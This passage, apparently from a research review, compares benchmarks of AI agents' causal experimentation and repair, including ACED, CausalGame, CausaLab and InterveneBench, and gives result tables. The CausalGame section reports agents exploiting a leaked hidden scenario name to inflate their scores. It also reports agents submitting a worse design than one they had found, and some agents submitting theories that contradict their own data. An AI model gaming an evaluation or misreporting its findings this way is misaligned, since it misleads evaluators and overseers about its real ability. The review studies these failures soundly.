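The GPT models nearly always tested the right levers in the right direction, but in about half of the systems they never found the dose or combination that worked. Gemini chose levers about as well as Opus did but almost never found a working fix with them. Several open models had trouble earlier and often didn't test a true lever on its own. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed to recognise success.

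### Posed questions and open problems

Each question in the query suite sets a specific task, such as listing every cause of a variable or choosing an action that meets a stated condition, in a hidden system of 10 to 30 variables. The agent has four turns to request data and answer. The researchers ran each model with three agent programs. One could not write code, one could, and a modular one split the work into stages such as planning and interpretation.

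| Model | No code | With code | Modular | Repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 86% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% | 89% | 91% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 79% | 90% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73% | 77% | 79% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63% | 77% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 77% | 41% | 43% |

Gemini's results show that a model can answer posed causal questions well and still be almost unable to find out what is wrong with a system. There is weaker evidence that a model can repair systems well but answer posed questions badly. The two best repairers did badly on posed questions mainly with the modular program, and they scored 77% with code. The interface may also have hindered them. A separate program, run by a Claude model, translated the agents' requests into experiments, and rejected requests still used up a turn. It accepted 94% of requests from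 Claude agents but only 79% of those from other agents.

### Decisions with a protected outcome

Some queries in the suite require the agent to improve one outcome without harming another, a type of decision directly relevant to safety. In one example, the agent has to speed up the detection of a disorder without creating more false positives. The right choice is an expanded metabolic panel, which raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves the false-positive burden almost unchanged.

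The researchers score such a decision by numbering the ordered states of each outcome and comparing averages. If a burden can be low (0), moderate (1) or high (2), with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average is 0.7. A safe action may change the protected outcome's average by at most 0.05, equivalent to moving 5% of cases from low to moderate. Suppose one action improves the target by 0.40 but raises the burden by 0.15, and another improves the target by 0.25 and raises the burden by 0.02. An agent that considers only the target will wrongly choose the first action, which exceeds the 0.05 limit.

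This was the hardest of the five decision types. Across all 17 models, accuracy was 55% without code, 45% with code and 51% with the modular program, compared with 71% to 86% for the other four types. There were 12 safety decisions, and these are the numbers that some of the models got right (one result is missing for Claude Sonnet 5.5 without code):

| Model | No code | With code | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
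| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8 of 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 3 | 0 |

With only 12 decisions, a score of 11 is compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to nearly 100%. The choice of program also mattered as much as the choice of model. Gemini got ten decisions right without code and four with it, so a safety score for a model alone would be misleading.

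The questions were answerable within the limits. A classical procedure that compared candidate actions and eliminated the worse ones got 98% of the 60 decisions right, which is about as high as possible because one had no correct answer.

Not every wrong answer would have caused harm, because unreadable answers, refusals to choose and safe actions that don't help enough also count as wrong. An overseer can hand the decision to a person if the agent gives no answer, but may follow a harmful recommendation that the agent makes confidently. The results would be much more useful for safety if harmful, ineffective and missing answers were reported separately.

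A related type of decision requires an action that helps every subgroup, and models got about 80% of these right. They almost never succeeded in the repair suite, where they weren't told that a subgroup might respond differently. The systems in that suite also had a second cause, which explains some of the difference, but an agent that can protect a subgroup when asked may still not notice on its own when it needs to.

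### A simple script does nearly as well

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues also wrote a short procedure for the repair suite. It takes one batch of measurements and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the one or two that work. The procedure fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. A procedure that first inferred a causal graph and then ran similar tests fixed 46%. Setting controls at random fixed 13%, and six of the 12 language models fixed fewer than that.

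The script works because it uses correlation only to decide what to test. A confounded control may reach the top three, but the experiment will show that changing it does nothing, and testing both directions corrects for correlations with the wrong sign. The script never fixed a system with competing causes or a hidden subtype. It fixed about 68% of the systems with neither feature in the full set of 540, and Astra fixed 67% of such systems in its smaller set.

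The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the script kept all its data and didn't have to explain anything. When the researchers showed the models their full histories, Astra's fix rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%, and its acceptance rate from 41% to 56%. Qwen3.8-27B's acceptance rate rose from 4% to 19%. Opus's fix rate rose by 13 points, but it explained hardly any more systems. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change. The standard scores therefore partly measure how well a model takes notes.

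These results come from single runs, and runs vary a lot. Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs with the same setup, and a standard significance test of the difference between the first two gave p = 0.003. The p-value of 0.02 for Astra's improvement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although Astra scored higher with full history than in any of its three ordinary runs.

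Classical methods also did well in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), where the task was to recover a whole graph from data and a few interventions. The PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions had an F1 of 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9% for GPT-5.4 and 23.6% for random graphs. About two thirds of the algorithm's proposed arrows were correct, compared with about one third of the language models'.

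### Why agents run the wrong experiments

If X affects Y only through a mediator M, changing X still changes Y, so an agent that tests X alone may wrongly conclude that X is a direct cause. Holding M fixed while changing X would reveal the mistake. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents run such controlled experiments when they have to buy their data and identify the direct causes of an outcome.

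Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it had data from controlled experiments, and in nine when the experiments left the other variables free. When it had to plan its own experiments in a system whose graph it already knew, it did not run a controlled experiment in any of 15 attempts.

A budget 125 times as large raised one agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, but the agent still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. It mostly tested more variables in the same uncontrolled way. Three other models ran controlled experiments when given five-step written instructions, and then succeeded on 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra ran such experiments without instructions and succeeded on all 15 systems.

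Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the classified errors in their main setting to experimental design and the rest to later steps. This figure depends on how they count errors, since an agent that never tests a variable has no result to misinterpret. In 80% of the attempts with stored observational data, the agent already had enough data to identify the causes by statistical adjustment but didn't do the analysis. These agents seem to have failed to use evidence at least as much as they failed to collect it.

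Agents also have trouble when two causes must act together. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and language models four objects and a machine that two of the objects could switch on. In some trials either object was enough, and in others the machine needed both. Participants chose their own tests, then named the objects and the rule. The table shows how many got everything right:

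| Participants | Either object is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

One successful test of a single object reveals a cause if either object is enough, but if both are needed, every such test fails and the agent has to try combinations. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes the same weakness in language agents tested in 2025. GPT-5 nearly overcame it in this small task, but Opus 5.5's 3% on the synergy systems suggests that the problem can return with 25 controls instead of four objects.

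### Good results from a wrong model

An agent can predict a system's behavior accurately without understanding its causal structure. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents study measurements of crystals, run experiments on one crystal and predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same rules. With measurements alone, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of systems with six variables, but the causal graphs it inferred had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also experiment, its accuracy fell to 80% and the F1 of its graphs rose to 0.80. The agent that could experiment would probably be more useful to someone planning to intervene on the crystals.

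The agents also stopped too early. They typically left about half of their experiments unused, and the agents that failed often submitted a theory that contradicted their own data. Requiring one check of the theory against the data raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to design drones that would survive a mission. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so most of the drones that return have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only these survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drone less likely to survive. This is the same selection problem as in the school and Covid-19 examples, but here the agent could correct it by experimenting.

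The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved a survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 52.0% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Other language models graded the agents' reports and gave any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. In about 10% of the antenna sessions, the agent found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one.

The software accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario, such as "deployment zone trap", and some agents used it, which raised their survival rate by 18.5 points on average. The researchers removed the leak before collecting their main results. An evaluator who doesn't read the agent's log could easily mistake this kind of success for causal reasoning.

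### Real policies and synthetic worlds

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) draws on 744 published studies of real policies, such as tax reforms and changes to health insurance. A model reads about a policy and its setting, then proposes how to measure the policy's effect, including the method, the comparison groups and the assumptions. The model runs no experiment, so the benchmark tests only planning. To limit contamination, the main results use 74 papers published in 2025.

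GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, and chose the same method as the original study 49.3% of the time. That is a poor result, because always choosing difference-in-differences would have matched 57% of the studies (42 of 74), more than any model did unaided. This method compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. A system of seven cooperating agents, which tested its plans on simulated data, raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665.

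The benchmark compares every proposal with the published research design, but a different design can also be sound, just as two adjustment sets can both be valid. Synthetic systems have a complete answer key, which real cases lack, but it is harder to know what success in them implies about a real hospital or factory.

Synthetic tests may underestimate agents in one respect. ACED assigns causal roles at random, so expertise is useless, whereas in a real greenhouse an agronomist's knowledge of irrigation would quickly narrow the search. A model that fails in ACED's greenhouse might do reasonably well in a real one, at least if the problem is familiar.

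In other respects they are too easy. The agent receives a complete list of controls, and some control or combination of controls always solves the problem. ACED's systems don't change over time, and its instruments are always accurate. Experiments use up part of the agent's budget but harm nobody, even in the simulated clinical ward, where the agent can set any control to any value on 400 units with no penalty if those units do badly. In a real ward, the choice of experiments would be a safety decision. An agent with a perfect repair score might have reached it through trials that no ethics committee would allow.

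Rankings on one test don't reliably carry over to another. Scores on *CausalGame* correlated only weakly with scores on most established benchmarks of general ability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the top of one ACED suite and near the bottom of the other. If performance changes this much between two simulated suites by the same researchers, a score on either is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a real laboratory. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues, all warn against treating success in their synthetic systems as a sign that an agent is ready for real scientific or policy work.

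*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by using real laboratory records to supply the results of an agent's experiments. It cites evaluations in which simulated feedback differed from that of real environments and users. However, records can't directly show the result of an experiment that nobody ran. A stronger test would give the same agents a simulated system and a real one where mistakes do little harm, such as a greenhouse bench or a test server, and check whether agents that do better in the simulation also make better repairs to the real system.
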